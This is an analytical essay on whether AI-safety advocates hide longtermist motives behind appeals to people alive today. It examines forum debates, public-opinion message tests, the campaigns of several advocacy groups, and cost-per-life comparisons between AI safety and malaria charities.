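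The author also admitted choosing the comparison because it was "emotionally visceral". Some readers on the Effective Altruism Forum found it uncomfortable, and one worried about the mental health of young members. The author shared that worry and accepted that the post might have done more harm than good. The author was clearly trying to move readers, but also believed what the post said.

### MacAskill's reply

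MacAskill answered Alexander's post at length around the time *What We Owe the Future* came out. He said the question "keeps me up at night". He proposed promoting both existential risk and longtermism, seeing which caught on, and shaping the successful ideas, which he called "memes", so that they were "vibrant and compelling (in ways we endorse)". One reader disliked the word because it sounded "as if we're trying to trick people". MacAskill insisted that people promote only ideas they believe, which rules out lying but still allows a speaker to leave out the belief that matters most to them.

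His main objection to Alexander addressed that problem. He was nervous of promoting anything but what "we fundamentally believe", by which he meant that people should promote their goals, not just the means to them. He gave the example of telling people to eat less meat for their health. They may eat less beef but more chicken. If the campaigner's real goal was to spare animals, this could make things worse, since it takes many chickens to replace one cow.

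For a longtermist, reducing the risk from AI is a means to a good long-run future. MacAskill imagined a case in which AI progress slowed for ten years and the near-term danger seemed smaller. People who had joined out of fear would then do "whatever" they liked instead of moving to the next best way of helping future generations, and their recruiters would get a bad reputation. He also worried that these recruits would overlook other ways for the future to go badly, such as humans using a safe AI to lock in poor values, and that some might even want to speed AI up.

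A programmer who took a job in AI safety because she was afraid of dying has every reason to do something else if the danger passes. Her departure is a loss only to someone who also wanted her for another purpose. MacAskill's worry is therefore good evidence for the critics that a longtermist and a frightened recruit can want different things from the same job. But he concluded that longtermists should tell people about the future generations they care about, which is the opposite of what critics accuse them of doing.

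He also doubted that AI risk was the more popular message. Early reviews of his book were mostly positive, he wrote, while many people hated the idea of AI risk and saw it as "a tech bro issue, or doomsday cultism". The reviews are weak evidence, since reviewers were responding to a whole book and its author had reason to be pleased with them. He said he leaned towards promoting longtermism because it was closer to what he believed, and because he couldn't tell which message did better with the public. Popularity was one of his reasons, but the case that public relations was his motive would be stronger if he had known which message was more popular.

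One reader replied that anyone who accepted the arguments about AI would hardly need longtermism as well, and worried that such people might stay away if they thought they also had to care about 10<sup>30</sup> future people. On this view, it is unfair to make a contentious moral theory sound required.

A commenter on *We should say more than x risk is high* called strong longtermism a niche position, but thought MacAskill's weaker definition was so close to common sense that it could sound patronising.

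A psychology professor in the thread liked longtermism and wanted it to reach religious people and conservatives, but warned that many of them would find a future full of machines not worth saving. The professor therefore advised effective altruists to make the long-term future sound "familiar enough to be worth fighting for" when presenting longtermism to the public. Torres suspects MacAskill of doing something very similar by leaving digital people out of his book. But the advice was one reader's suggestion, and other readers challenged the professor's account of what Christians believe.

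### Zabel's memo

Zabel had more influence over recruiting than Nanda or Alexander, because she led the Open Philanthropy team that funded much of the longtermist recruiting. Her essay *EA and Longtermism* (2023) began as a memo for a 2022 retreat, and she published it as her own hypothesis, not the funder's position. She complained that colleagues were using "increasingly awkward and convoluted rhetorical maneuvers" to call people who shared their priorities effective altruists or longtermists.

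Zabel and many of her colleagues had come to existential risk through effective altruism and then longtermism. By 2022 she expected dangerous technology soon enough that her concern no longer depended on either. She asked her colleagues to imagine waking up with no memory of the movement and hearing the arguments about imminent dangers. She thought they would be unlikely to decide that teaching people moral philosophy first was the best way to recruit them, and would instead say that "you and your loved ones might literally die" because a few people were reckless with technology.

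Zabel wrote that she saw this message as true, but her own aim was wider. She wanted to make the future better "for sentient beings", and she could imagine concluding that the wellbeing of digital minds mattered more than keeping AI under human control. Recruits who cared only about existential risk would then be less helpful to her. She thought this was worth watching but didn't outweigh the benefits of recruiting them. A critic can fairly say that the pitch leaves out part of what she wants, even though the part it includes was enough to justify her priority.

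Honesty was one of Zabel's reasons for changing the pitch. She found it "a bit dicey" to introduce people to effective altruism while expecting them to end up working on something more specific. Gleiberman makes a similar complaint much more harshly. The commenter JBentham replied to Zabel that her alternative could also be dishonest if recruiters relied on arguments they themselves did not find the most compelling. JBentham thought recruiters could avoid this by stating their own views and making clear that they were also appealing to people with different ones.

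The objection doesn't apply to Vanessa, the AI safety researcher who isn't a longtermist. She wrote under Zabel's post that the main case for preventing AI risk is that "otherwise we are all going to die". She would also take on talented people who just found the mathematics interesting. When she tells a recruit that AI might kill them both, she is giving her main reason, whereas a longtermist colleague could say the same thing and leave out most of his.

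In a comment on Zabel's post, Arepo also made an early version of the complaint about the word "existential". Arepo wanted the movement either to do more work on disasters that would kill, say, 90% of humanity or to be explicit about which causes it favoured.

Most of the comments were friendly, but they came from a community that depended heavily on Zabel's employer for money. One commenter, OllieBase, wrote that people had an incentive not to disagree with funders, and offered some criticism partly to encourage others to do the same. The general agreement is therefore weaker evidence of members' views than it looks.

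Zabel herself supplied some of the best counterevidence. A surprisingly large share of the people doing valuable work on existential risk had come through effective altruism, and in 2022 she knew of relatively few who had come to AI or biosecurity because of the danger alone. She wanted to shift a moderate amount of effort for a few years while still bringing people in through effective altruism.

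### What the public prefers

Participants in the debate knew little about what audiences thought. MacAskill cited message tests by Rethink Priorities that found the educated public reacted about equally well to longtermism and existential risk. One of the three best messages said it was important to ensure a good future for "our children's children" and their children. Another said that any one threat might be unlikely in a given year, but the odds that your children or grandchildren would face one were uncomfortably high. The third used the pandemic to argue for preparing for threats to humanity's long-term future.

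A reader said that two of these messages were more about risk than longtermism, and asked for the data. MacAskill had not given the sample size. According to him, the tests had not included a message about AI risk, though AI came last when people rated how much the government should prepare for each of about ten dangers.

Manifund's *Experiments to test EA longtermist framings and branding*, a publicly posted funding proposal, said the debate had rested largely on "a priori speculation". In November 2024 Rethink Priorities published *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism*, which reports three pilot studies. Open Philanthropy and donors on the Manifund website paid for the work.

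| Sample | What people rated | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,400 US adults | Eight causes, each in a moderate or a more controversial wording | The controversial wording was usually less popular |
| About 2,100 US adults | Names of ideas, descriptions of them, or both | Longtermism did consistently badly, and reducing global catastrophic risk did fairly well |
| About 1,200 UK adults | Specific causes and broader ideas, with descriptions | AI safety scored 6.00 out of 7, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95 and longtermism 4.75 |

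These results count against MacAskill's guess that his weaker version of longtermism was, if anything, the more popular message. The American study described longtermism much as he does, as the view that influencing the long-term future is "a key moral priority of our time". In the British study, Rethink Priorities estimated that about 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism. Still, people mildly liked longtermism on average, rating it above the scale's midpoint of 4.

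The comparison was slightly uneven because the description of longtermism was abstract and mentioned effects "hundreds or thousands of years away", while the description of catastrophic risk listed pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. Rethink Priorities warned that different wording might change the results. It had asked how much people liked each idea, not whether they would change careers because of it or stay once the danger looked smaller, which was MacAskill's worry. None of the wordings included the claim that AI might kill the respondents and everyone they knew, so the survey did not test Alexander's pitch.

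Before publishing, the researchers also asked forecasters on a prediction market to guess six of the results. The forecasters got only two right. For example, they failed to predict that British people would like AI safety more than effective giving. But they correctly guessed that Americans would prefer the term "existential risk reduction" to "longtermism". Someone who dropped "longtermism" because they thought it was unpopular would have been right, even without data.

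Torres suspects that MacAskill left digital people out of his book for fear of putting readers off. The American study of causes can't show whether he did, but if so, the fear was reasonable. Work on the wellbeing of possible digital minds polled poorly, and much worse when the description mentioned that they might be conscious. Rethink Priorities itself wrote that advocates should not use such tests to "disguise their true beliefs".

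Fear of extinction doesn't seem to be an especially good way to win people over either. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a message test with 1,063 people in which AI's risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. An advocate who cared only about attracting support would do better to talk about unemployment, so those who keep warning of extinction probably aren't doing so just to win support.

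An advocate worried about extinction could be tempted by the same result to campaign on jobs instead, just as Alice used talk of racial discrimination to recruit Bob. If the campaign led to a law that protected jobs but did nothing to prevent extinction, the advocate would also have failed by their own standards, like MacAskill's campaigner whose audience switches to chicken.

### Is longtermism worth mentioning?

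By 2025 some effective altruists thought the argument about longtermism had become a waste of time. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* argues that people don't need longtermism to care about existential risk or other global catastrophes, though they may need it for work to improve the far future beyond ensuring that humanity survives. Even for that work, it favors discussing whether a particular action will have lasting good effects over discussing whether longtermism is true.

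*Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet*, also from 2025, is harsher. It calls longtermism "boring, disappointing, overly philosophical, and insufficiently practical", and suggests that outsiders who find it radical have usually confused it with something else, such as transhumanism. If longtermism recommends nothing new, an advocate who doesn't mention it isn't hiding much that would affect the listener.

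Some who replied to *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* thought longtermism still made a large difference. One argued that the case for working on existential risk depends on concern for future people, because preventing malaria saves living people more cheaply. Another disputed this cost comparison, which depends on how much a given sum of money can reduce the risk.

A third commenter said that longtermist writing had significantly influenced most of the influential people in technical AI safety, and that Open Philanthropy's work on AI and biosecurity was hard to explain without it. The post's author agreed that longtermism had motivated many people, but estimated a 10% to 40% chance that it had also driven away a number of less philosophical people who would have done useful work.

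If the commenter is right, many people now warning about the danger to living people first came to the subject through arguments about the far future. A critic may see the newer reason as a cover for the older one, but people can also keep doing something after their reason has changed. Someone who moved to a city for a job may stay because of her friends, and she isn't lying when she says so. We can check by asking whether she would stay if she lost the job. Similarly, Zabel said she would continue her work if she gave up longtermism.

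## How the case is put to the public

Effective altruists argued on their forum about what they ought to tell outsiders. Readers can also compare what advocates told outsiders with what the same groups wrote for colleagues. If the critics are right, the public texts should cite the lives of people alive now, and the texts for colleagues should add that the far future matters more.

### The public statements

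*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It has more than 31,000 signatures. The letter asked whether people should automate all the jobs, develop minds that might "replace us", risk losing control of civilisation, or let machines spread propaganda. It doesn't use the word "extinction" or estimate how many people might live in the future. Its notes do cite Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and several papers on existential risk, so readers could trace some of the worry to its sources.

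The notes also cite "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about large language models by Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and others. In a reply from Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023), they traced the fears expressed in the letter to longtermism, "a dangerous ideology" that in their view ignores the harm AI is doing now. They described the Future of Life Institute as generally aligned with a vision in which enhanced posthumans colonise space and create "trillions of digital people".

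They did not quote the institute to support this description, and nothing in the letter depends on digital people. Someone who only wants to keep her job has a reason to sign it. The critics also complained that the letter addressed none of the current harms, such as exploited workers and the spread of synthetic media. This is fair about the workers, whom the letter doesn't mention. It is less fair about synthetic media, because the letter asks for watermarks to help people tell real images from fake ones, and the critics said they agreed with that.

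Other critics suspected different motives. Margaret Mitchell, another author of the 2021 paper, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's priorities benefit "the supporters of FLI", whose major donors included the Musk Foundation. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* notes that none of the executives who called for the pause observed it, and suggests that the aim may have been "something else", at a time when politicians were discussing laws on present harms. If so, the hidden motive was commercial rather than a concern for unborn people. Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* comes closer to Torres's charge, reporting that several of the campaign's organisers and supporters were longtermists.

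Defenders reply that many signatories are not longtermists. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that its answers do not necessarily reflect the signatories' views. A signature shows that a person agreed with the letter, but it does not show that they shared its organisers' philosophy.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and lobbying nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The statement doesn't explain why extinction would be bad, so a parent afraid for their children and a strong longtermist could both sign it. It also lists AI "alongside" the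 other dangers, although a strong longtermist might rank extinction well above a pandemic from which humanity would recover.

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, list five main objections to the two appeals: that the risks are speculative, and that the warnings distract from real harms, are a tactic to avoid regulation, keep people from enjoying AI's benefits, and feed the hype. The legal scholar Ryan Calo, for instance, said that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by worsening inequality and degrading information. Critics could make all five even if every signatory feared only for their own life. Sætra and Danaher separately discuss critics who suspect "a more sinister agenda", among whom they count Gebru and Torres.

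AlgorithmWatch makes a version of the charge that fits the extinction statement better. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that warnings about extinction create an "illusion of neutrality". Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, so a person who warns of it doesn't seem to be taking a moral side. But the far-future case can then outweigh anything that happens to people now, including violations of their rights, and a listener who agrees that extinction is bad has not agreed to that calculation. This is a good objection to anyone whose priorities depend on the calculation, but it has less force against a signatory who thinks AI has a one-in-four chance of killing everyone, since that risk is alarming even if future people are not counted.

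The Future of Life Institute's statement of autumn 2025, which has over 134,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Torres complained that Yudkowsky and Soares's book hides the hope of building such systems one day. The institute's statement, by contrast, includes the conditions for lifting the ban in the demand itself, where people who want a permanent ban can see them.

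The institute has also appealed openly to the long term. In February 2024 it joined the Elders, a group of former world leaders, in asking governments for "long-view leadership" on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. About four months earlier, it and the youth group Encode Justice published a letter about both current and future harms from AI.

### Humans in Control

Vael Gates founded the campaign Humans in Control in the United States in January 2026. The campaign has described itself both to the public and to people interested in AI safety.

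Humans in Control uses the slogan "Protecting people today, safeguarding humanity tomorrow" on its donation page, where it promises to protect children, families, communities and future generations from unchecked AI. It mentions shielding children from harmful content, holding companies and governments responsible, and keeping humanity in control of AI.

The group also wrote a much longer account for LessWrong, *Announcing Humans in Control* (2026), because it expected some readers there to volunteer or donate. This post covers child safety and human control too, along with jobs, scams, surveillance and data centres, but it doesn't mention future generations. If the group were hiding a concern for the far future from the public, it would probably have mentioned that concern to these potential supporters.

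The group told LessWrong readers some things it did not tell donors, mostly about strategy. The group wants the winner of the 2028 presidential election to act on AI safeguards in early 2029. Its longer-term goal is a verifiable international agreement that nobody may develop superintelligent AI without strong scientific evidence that people can control it. The donation page doesn't mention a treaty.

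The group also told LessWrong readers how the plan might fail. People might care about the harms AI does now but not want to organise against loss of control. The group's education programmes therefore "connect present-day harms", such as job losses and dangers to children, to catastrophic risks. Volunteers might also campaign for policies that don't reduce the risks the group worries about.

That second worry recalls Alice's recruitment of Bob. The difference is that *Announcing Humans in Control* promises "public clarity on our strategic focus", and one of the group's three ground rules is that nobody should build AI that people cannot control. A mother who donates because a chatbot upset her son can see that the group has a wider purpose, though she may be surprised by how much of its effort is aimed at a treaty on superintelligence.

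### ControlAI and deepfakes

ControlAI, a campaign group that started shortly before the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, now makes the same case to the public and to colleagues in AI safety. It tells the public that companies are racing to build superintelligence, that humanity could lose control over its future, and that leading scientists warn of extinction. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026), who devised the campaign, explains its reasoning to readers of LessWrong. He argues that most politicians have never heard of the danger but need little persuading once they have, because they "do care about everyone (including themselves) staying alive". This argument appeals to concern for people alive today, and he doesn't add one about the far future.

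ControlAI's earlier work fits the critics' suspicions better. From December 2023 to June 2024 it campaigned for a ban on deepfakes, realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* cites sexual imagery, fraud and misinformation as the reasons for a ban. The group won public support from 64 British legislators and built a coalition of organisations "chiefly outside the AI risk sphere".

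Two years later, Alfour gave another reason on LessWrong. He wrote that ControlAI had begun with short campaigns on the Bletchley summit, the European Union's AI Act and deepfakes "to get things going funding-wise". These covered extinction "but also many other things". ControlAI later raised money for a long campaign about superintelligence. Alfour doesn't say who the early donors were or what ControlAI told them, so he could mean that donors would pay only for short campaigns, or that the group needed a record of success before it could ask for more. Either way, the need for funds appears only in the text for colleagues.

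But ControlAI hadn't kept its fear of extinction secret. Its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, about its work around the summit, says that the AI companies themselves put the chance of advanced AI "wiping out humanity" at 10–25%. A legislator who looked into the group before supporting its deepfake policy had a fair chance of discovering this fear.

In the comments under Alfour's post, Habryka, formerly of the Long-Term Future Fund, accused ControlAI of using cherry-picked statistics to exaggerate the danger of deepfakes. He guessed that the campaign was in bad faith and was really meant to slow AI down. He thought that heavily regulating AI because of deepfakes would not be worth it if AI posed no risk of extinction.

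Alfour denied that the campaign had misled anyone. He answered that deepfakes make identity theft and scams much easier, and that most people, especially those who don't know about the risk of extinction, consider stopping pornography made without someone's consent a moral priority. He also asked which passages had exaggerated the harm. These are good reasons for a campaign against deepfakes, but Alfour didn't say whether ControlAI would have run one if it hadn't feared extinction.

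He now opposes this sort of campaign. He says experts had warned ControlAI that politicians couldn't hear about extinction and advised it to concentrate on "current issues". He doesn't name the experts, but if his account is accurate, some people in AI safety recommended campaigning on present harms because extinction sounded too extreme. They would have been keeping quiet about a danger to people alive today, rather than about a concern for the far future.

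Alfour says ControlAI proved these experts wrong by briefing more than 150 British lawmakers, 112 of whom supported its campaign on extinction and superintelligence. One less impressed reader counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the supporters. The reader searched for what five of them had said about AI and found one speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the reader found either nothing or comments about deepfakes, sexualised images or data centres. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a politician may sign a statement about extinction and still spend more time on harms that constituents can already see.

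Others in the field think it has talked about extinction too much, or at least too soon. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a technical community focused on existential risk warned of the danger before building a broad coalition.

### Child safety and the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute has campaigned on several present harms. In February 2024 it launched a Campaign to Ban Deepfakes, whose supporters included ControlAI, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and women's rights organisations. The institute's *Combatting Deepfakes* cites a 3,000% rise in deepfake fraud between 2022 and 2023 and gives much the same reasons as ControlAI did.

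The Protect What's Human advertising campaign followed two years later in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, said the campaign could spend up to $8 million to reach the millions of Americans "already feeling AI's impact". *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (Cardinal & Pine, 2026) describes $1.2 million of advertising in North Carolina alone, with a message about protecting relationships, values and the workforce.

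The institute also pays people who make online videos and other content about AI safety. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the institute has funded 30 such projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. Some creators who have worked with the AI safety movement post mostly about other subjects, so their followers may not expect a campaign message.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the institute, explained the strategy to TechCrunch in March 2026. According to the article, *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen*, he regards child safety as the issue most likely to break the political deadlock over AI. He wants companies to test chatbots and companion apps before release to see whether they encourage suicide or manipulate children emotionally. If an adult can go to jail for urging a child to kill himself, he asked, "why is it different if a machine does it?" He thinks that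 once the law requires tests for children's products, the requirement will expand to cover wider dangers.

Tegmark told the press that child safety matters to him partly because it could lead to rules on more powerful AI. A parent watching television in Iowa might not hear this, but both reasons, child safety itself and rules on more powerful AI, are public and concern people alive now. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, from the same month, puts human control first among its principles. According to TechCrunch, it also includes a moratorium on superintelligence until scientists have shown it to be safe. The institute's outreach page lists the advertising campaign alongside its work on superintelligent AI and says the campaign is meant to keep AI "safe and under our control".

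The testing rule would help children even if Tegmark is wrong and the rule never spreads to anything else. So would the Future of Life Institute's agreement with Florida to produce a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from companion apps. The institute's *Statement of Shared Principles on AI* lists the agreement as recent news. A parent who supports the institute for her child's sake gets at least part of what she wanted.

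### Humans First

In 2026 critics made a different accusation against Humans First, an American group that campaigns against AI companies. The Dossier's hostile account, *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, calls the group a censorship vehicle that effective altruists "disguised as something liberty loving Americans could believe in". David Sacks, then one of the White House's main advisers on AI, called it "a censorship power play" in a post during one of its events. The post received more than 21 million views, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

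The critics are right about where the group came from. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* confirms that two people from the Center for AI Safety, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, incorporated it in January 2026, and reports that the center lent it money. Open Philanthropy had given the center more than $10.5 million by early 2024. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder, so it is not a neutral source, but these facts help the critics.

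The group's public representatives are harder to tie to a longtermist plot. Joe Allen, who helped start the group but has since left, considers transhumanism a threat to society and was never convinced that AI would lead to collective ruin. Amy Kremer, a conservative activist who helped organise the rally before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, became its chair in April. She says she hadn't heard of effective altruism until a few months before the interview. She complains that big technology companies have bought off politicians.

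The group now concentrates on data centres. At a New Jersey protest that Humans First co-hosted, Transformer found that most of the protesters it spoke to knew little about the group beyond its name. Renee Spaziani, who helped organise the protest, said her focus was "on opposing the data center". She and her neighbours had been objecting at council meetings before they began working with Humans First. Even if the center's staff hoped that such protests would slow down AI, that would not change her reason for protesting.

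Weiss-Blatt made a broader version of the accusation in Fortune (2025), saying that the organisations warning about existential risk are a top-down movement, not a grassroots one. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister". Weiss-Blatt's own map of these organisations has hundreds of entries, and a shared vocabulary doesn't prove that they coordinate. The evidence that Humans First is centrally directed is its founders and the loan. Kremer told Transformer that the group had not yet repaid the loan, and declined to give its size. The group didn't answer Transformer's question about whether it had other funders.

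## Whether present lives alone justify the priority

Advocates answer the motte-and-bailey charge by saying that the danger to people now alive is reason enough to work on AI safety. "Enough" could mean that the danger justifies doing something about AI, putting AI ahead of every other cause, or spending the next dollar on AI safety. A town on a river may be right to build a flood wall even if its hospital matters more. And even if the wall was once the town's most urgent job, the next $1,000 may do more good at the hospital once the wall is four metres high.

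The critics' charge is about a movement's priorities. An advocate who shows only that AI deserves some attention has not answered it.

### The cost of saving a living person

A simple formula allows a comparison with other ways of saving lives:

cost per present life saved = money spent ÷ (reduction in the chance of extinction × number of people alive)

If spending $1 million lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, and 8.2 billion people are alive, it saves 8,200 lives on average, at about $122 each. That is an average over everything that might happen, and the spending will almost certainly make no difference.

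AI safety is usually compared with charities that fight malaria. GiveWell (2021, updated November 2025) estimates that saving a life costs an average of $3,500 to $5,500, depending on which of its four top charities does the work. At $4,500, the middle of that range, $1 billion saves about 222,000 people. To match this, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.0027 percentage points, or one in 37,000.

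Comparing AI safety with GiveWell's charities requires a guess about how much the spending lowers the chance of extinction, because nobody can measure a change as small as 0.01 percentage points. If that reduction costs $100 million, saving a life costs about $122, and AI safety saves 37 times as many people per dollar as the charities. If it costs $10 billion, a life costs about $12,200, and the charities save nearly three times as many people per dollar. The two are equal when the reduction costs about $3.7 billion.

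Counting years of life instead of lives makes AI safety look somewhat worse. Malaria kills mostly children under five, according to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, whereas extinction would kill people of every age. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis, 2018) assumes that the average person is 38 and has a life expectancy of 70.5, so extinction would take 32.5 years from each. By the same crude subtraction, a two-year-old saved from malaria gains 68.5 years, at about $66 per year of life. AI safety then does better than malaria prevention only if reducing extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points costs less than about $1.75 billion.

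The date of the disaster matters too. If AI killed everyone in 2066, today's 38-year-olds would be 78, and many of today's older people would already have died of something else. Someone who counts only people alive today should therefore care much more about dangers in the next decade or two than about later ones. This helps the case for AI safety if powerful AI is close, as many advocates believe.

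A donor who is uncertain about the cost of saving a life should average the possible numbers of lives saved, not the possible costs per life. Suppose she thinks $1 billion is equally likely to lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, at $122 a life, or by 0.001 percentage points, at $12,200 a life. Averaging the lives saved gives a cost of about $240 a life, while averaging the two costs gives about $6,000. The first figure is much lower because nearly all the expected lives come from the optimistic possibility.

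A sceptic can fairly complain that this rewards wishful thinking, since anyone who can't rule out a very optimistic figure will get an attractive average. The average must also include the chance of doing harm. If the donor's second possibility were that her money sped up dangerous research and raised the chance of extinction by 0.1 points, the expected benefit would be zero.

### Alexander's and Nanda's numbers

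Alexander compared AI with malaria in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. He estimated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse was worth 7,000 lives, which GiveWell-style charities could save for $30 million. He doubted that anyone would face this choice, because $30 million could "probably do much better" than one in a million.

Alexander gave no evidence for his claim about how far the money goes, and his argument depends on it. Paying $30 million for one chance in a million is the same rate as $3 billion for 0.01 percentage points, which is close to the point where AI safety and malaria nets are equally cost-effective. If he is wrong, someone who cares only about living people might do better to buy nets.

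In *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, Nanda argues that the main conclusions of effective altruists follow if AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, or if an engineered disease has at least a 0.1% chance of doing so. His own estimate for AI is 10–20%.

Even a 1% chance of killing 8.2 billion people amounts to 82 million expected deaths. That figure measures the size of the problem, but Nanda doesn't estimate how much of it a person or a grant can remove. He is mostly discussing careers, so suppose a programmer could either give GiveWell's charities $20,000 a year for forty years or spend those years working on AI safety. Her donations would save about 178 people, and her safety work would save as many in expectation if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 46 million.

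If the risk is 1%, she has to remove about one part in 460,000 of it to do as much good as by giving. We can judge how easy that is by looking at the whole field. Together, 4,600 people like her would have to remove a hundredth of the risk. If they could remove a tenth, each would do ten times as much good as by giving. If their research achieved nothing, they would have done more good by buying nets.

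Nanda writes that someone could accept his thresholds and still reasonably think climate change, global poverty or factory farming a bigger problem than AI, though he would disagree. He also compares his reasoning to ordinary engineering, where people want bridges and planes to be far safer than 99.9% without needing a theory of expected value. This is a good argument for taking a 1% risk seriously, but it doesn't show which risk to work on first.

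### A stress test

In August 2022 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum tested the claim that existential risk would be a priority even if future people didn't count, by estimating in several ways the cost of saving one living person or the equivalent. The member found it suspicious that people who cared about future generations and people who didn't would both end up working on the same thing.

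| Cause | Rough cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| AI risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Engineered pandemics | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| GiveWell's charities | $4,500 |

The AI figure started from an old estimate by 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year could reduce the risk by 1%. The author assumed the spending would have to continue for 30 years, totaling $3 billion, and took "1%" to mean a hundredth of the risk, not a full percentage point. Ord puts the risk from AI at 10%, so a hundredth of it is 0.1 percentage points, or 8 million of the 8 billion people then alive. Dividing $3 billion by 8 million gives $375 per person.

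On these numbers, AI safety saves living people at a twelfth of the cost of GiveWell's charities. But Ord's 10% is for existential catastrophe, which would not necessarily kill everyone. If half of that risk were extinction and the other half killed nobody, the cost per life saved would double to $750.

The other figures are even less reliable. For pandemics, the author began with a published estimate that worked out at about $104,000 a life, then divided it by roughly a hundred because it was meant to be conservative. The pandemic figure therefore assumes that about $2.4 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk, while the nuclear war figure assumes $25 billion. If the author had used $2.4 billion for both, preventing nuclear war would have cost about $120 a life and ranked ahead of AI.

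The author knew the estimates were rough, and treated causes within a factor of ten or even a hundred of each other as about equal. The author concluded that work on existential risk is probably competitive with other ways of helping people alive today, but that *strongly* prioritising it may require caring about future people.

Animal welfare is a serious rival here. Its $450 figure comes from weighting animals by their number of neurons, which several readers thought undervalued chickens. One thought work against factory farming might be 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as work on existential risk if future people aren't counted. Another pointed out that farmed chickens live between 40 days and two years. Most of the hens a campaign would help haven't hatched yet, so a donor who counts only those now alive would have to ignore these hens as well as future people.

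Alexander replied that ordinary people don't choose this way. If you ask someone whether to prevent the death of everyone she loves or give chickens bigger cages, her answer won't depend on a calculation. That is surely true, and it matters when speaking to the public. But he also wrote that his own longtermism, "such as it is", hinged on a feeling that human extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths". The stress test's author pointed out that Alexander's original post had left this out.

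### What the next dollar buys

An important criticism came from a commenter who had written about the same question for the 80,000 Hours newsletter. He agreed that making existential risk the *top* priority probably depends on caring a good deal about future people, because returns fall as spending rises. He thought the first $1 billion might be very cost-effective, but he expected the world to spend at least tens of billions over the next few decades, and guessed that a donation at that point would do 10 to 100 times less good per dollar than the first billion.

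He imagined that lowering existential risk by one percentage point might cost $10 billion, and that lowering it by a second point might cost more than $100 billion. With 8.2 billion people alive, the first point would cost $122 per life saved and the second more than $1,220. If a third point cost $1 trillion, each life saved would cost $12,200, and GiveWell's charities would save lives for less.

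One reason to expect this is that safeguards overlap. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, give an example with engineered diseases. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one escapes, and a 10% chance that an escaped disease causes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories halve the first chance, and better monitoring halves the second. Either measure alone lowers the total by 0.5 percentage points. But whichever measure comes second lowers it by only 0.25 points, because the other has already removed half the danger.

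The commenter thought it would be enough to value future generations at least 10 to 100 times as much as the present one, without accepting strong longtermism. That is far less than the trillions in Bostrom's arithmetic, and about the same as the upper limit in one of Karnofsky's "near-termist" views. But it still gives most of the weight to people who don't exist yet.

MacAskill had made a related point in a comment on Alexander's post. He thought that even people who cared only about the next 20 years should want the world to do far more about catastrophic risks. But he called the agreement between these people and longtermists "a very fragile state of affairs", which more money for reducing existential risk could easily upset.

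Some people close to the main funder also doubted that present lives were enough to justify the priority. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote on Twitter that AI risk was hard to reduce, so reducing it might be a better use of money than malaria nets only if future people were counted. He thought the 80,000 Hours estimate was much too optimistic given the grants available. The stress test's author reported that Berger, now the chief executive, had similar doubts.

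This is better evidence for the critics than most of what they cite. It suggests that in 2022 at least one person helping to choose the grants did not think they were clearly better than malaria nets if only people alive today count. But Muehlhauser said so publicly, and only tentatively. He also wrote before many people in the field came to expect powerful AI sooner, and an earlier arrival would strengthen the case based on present lives.

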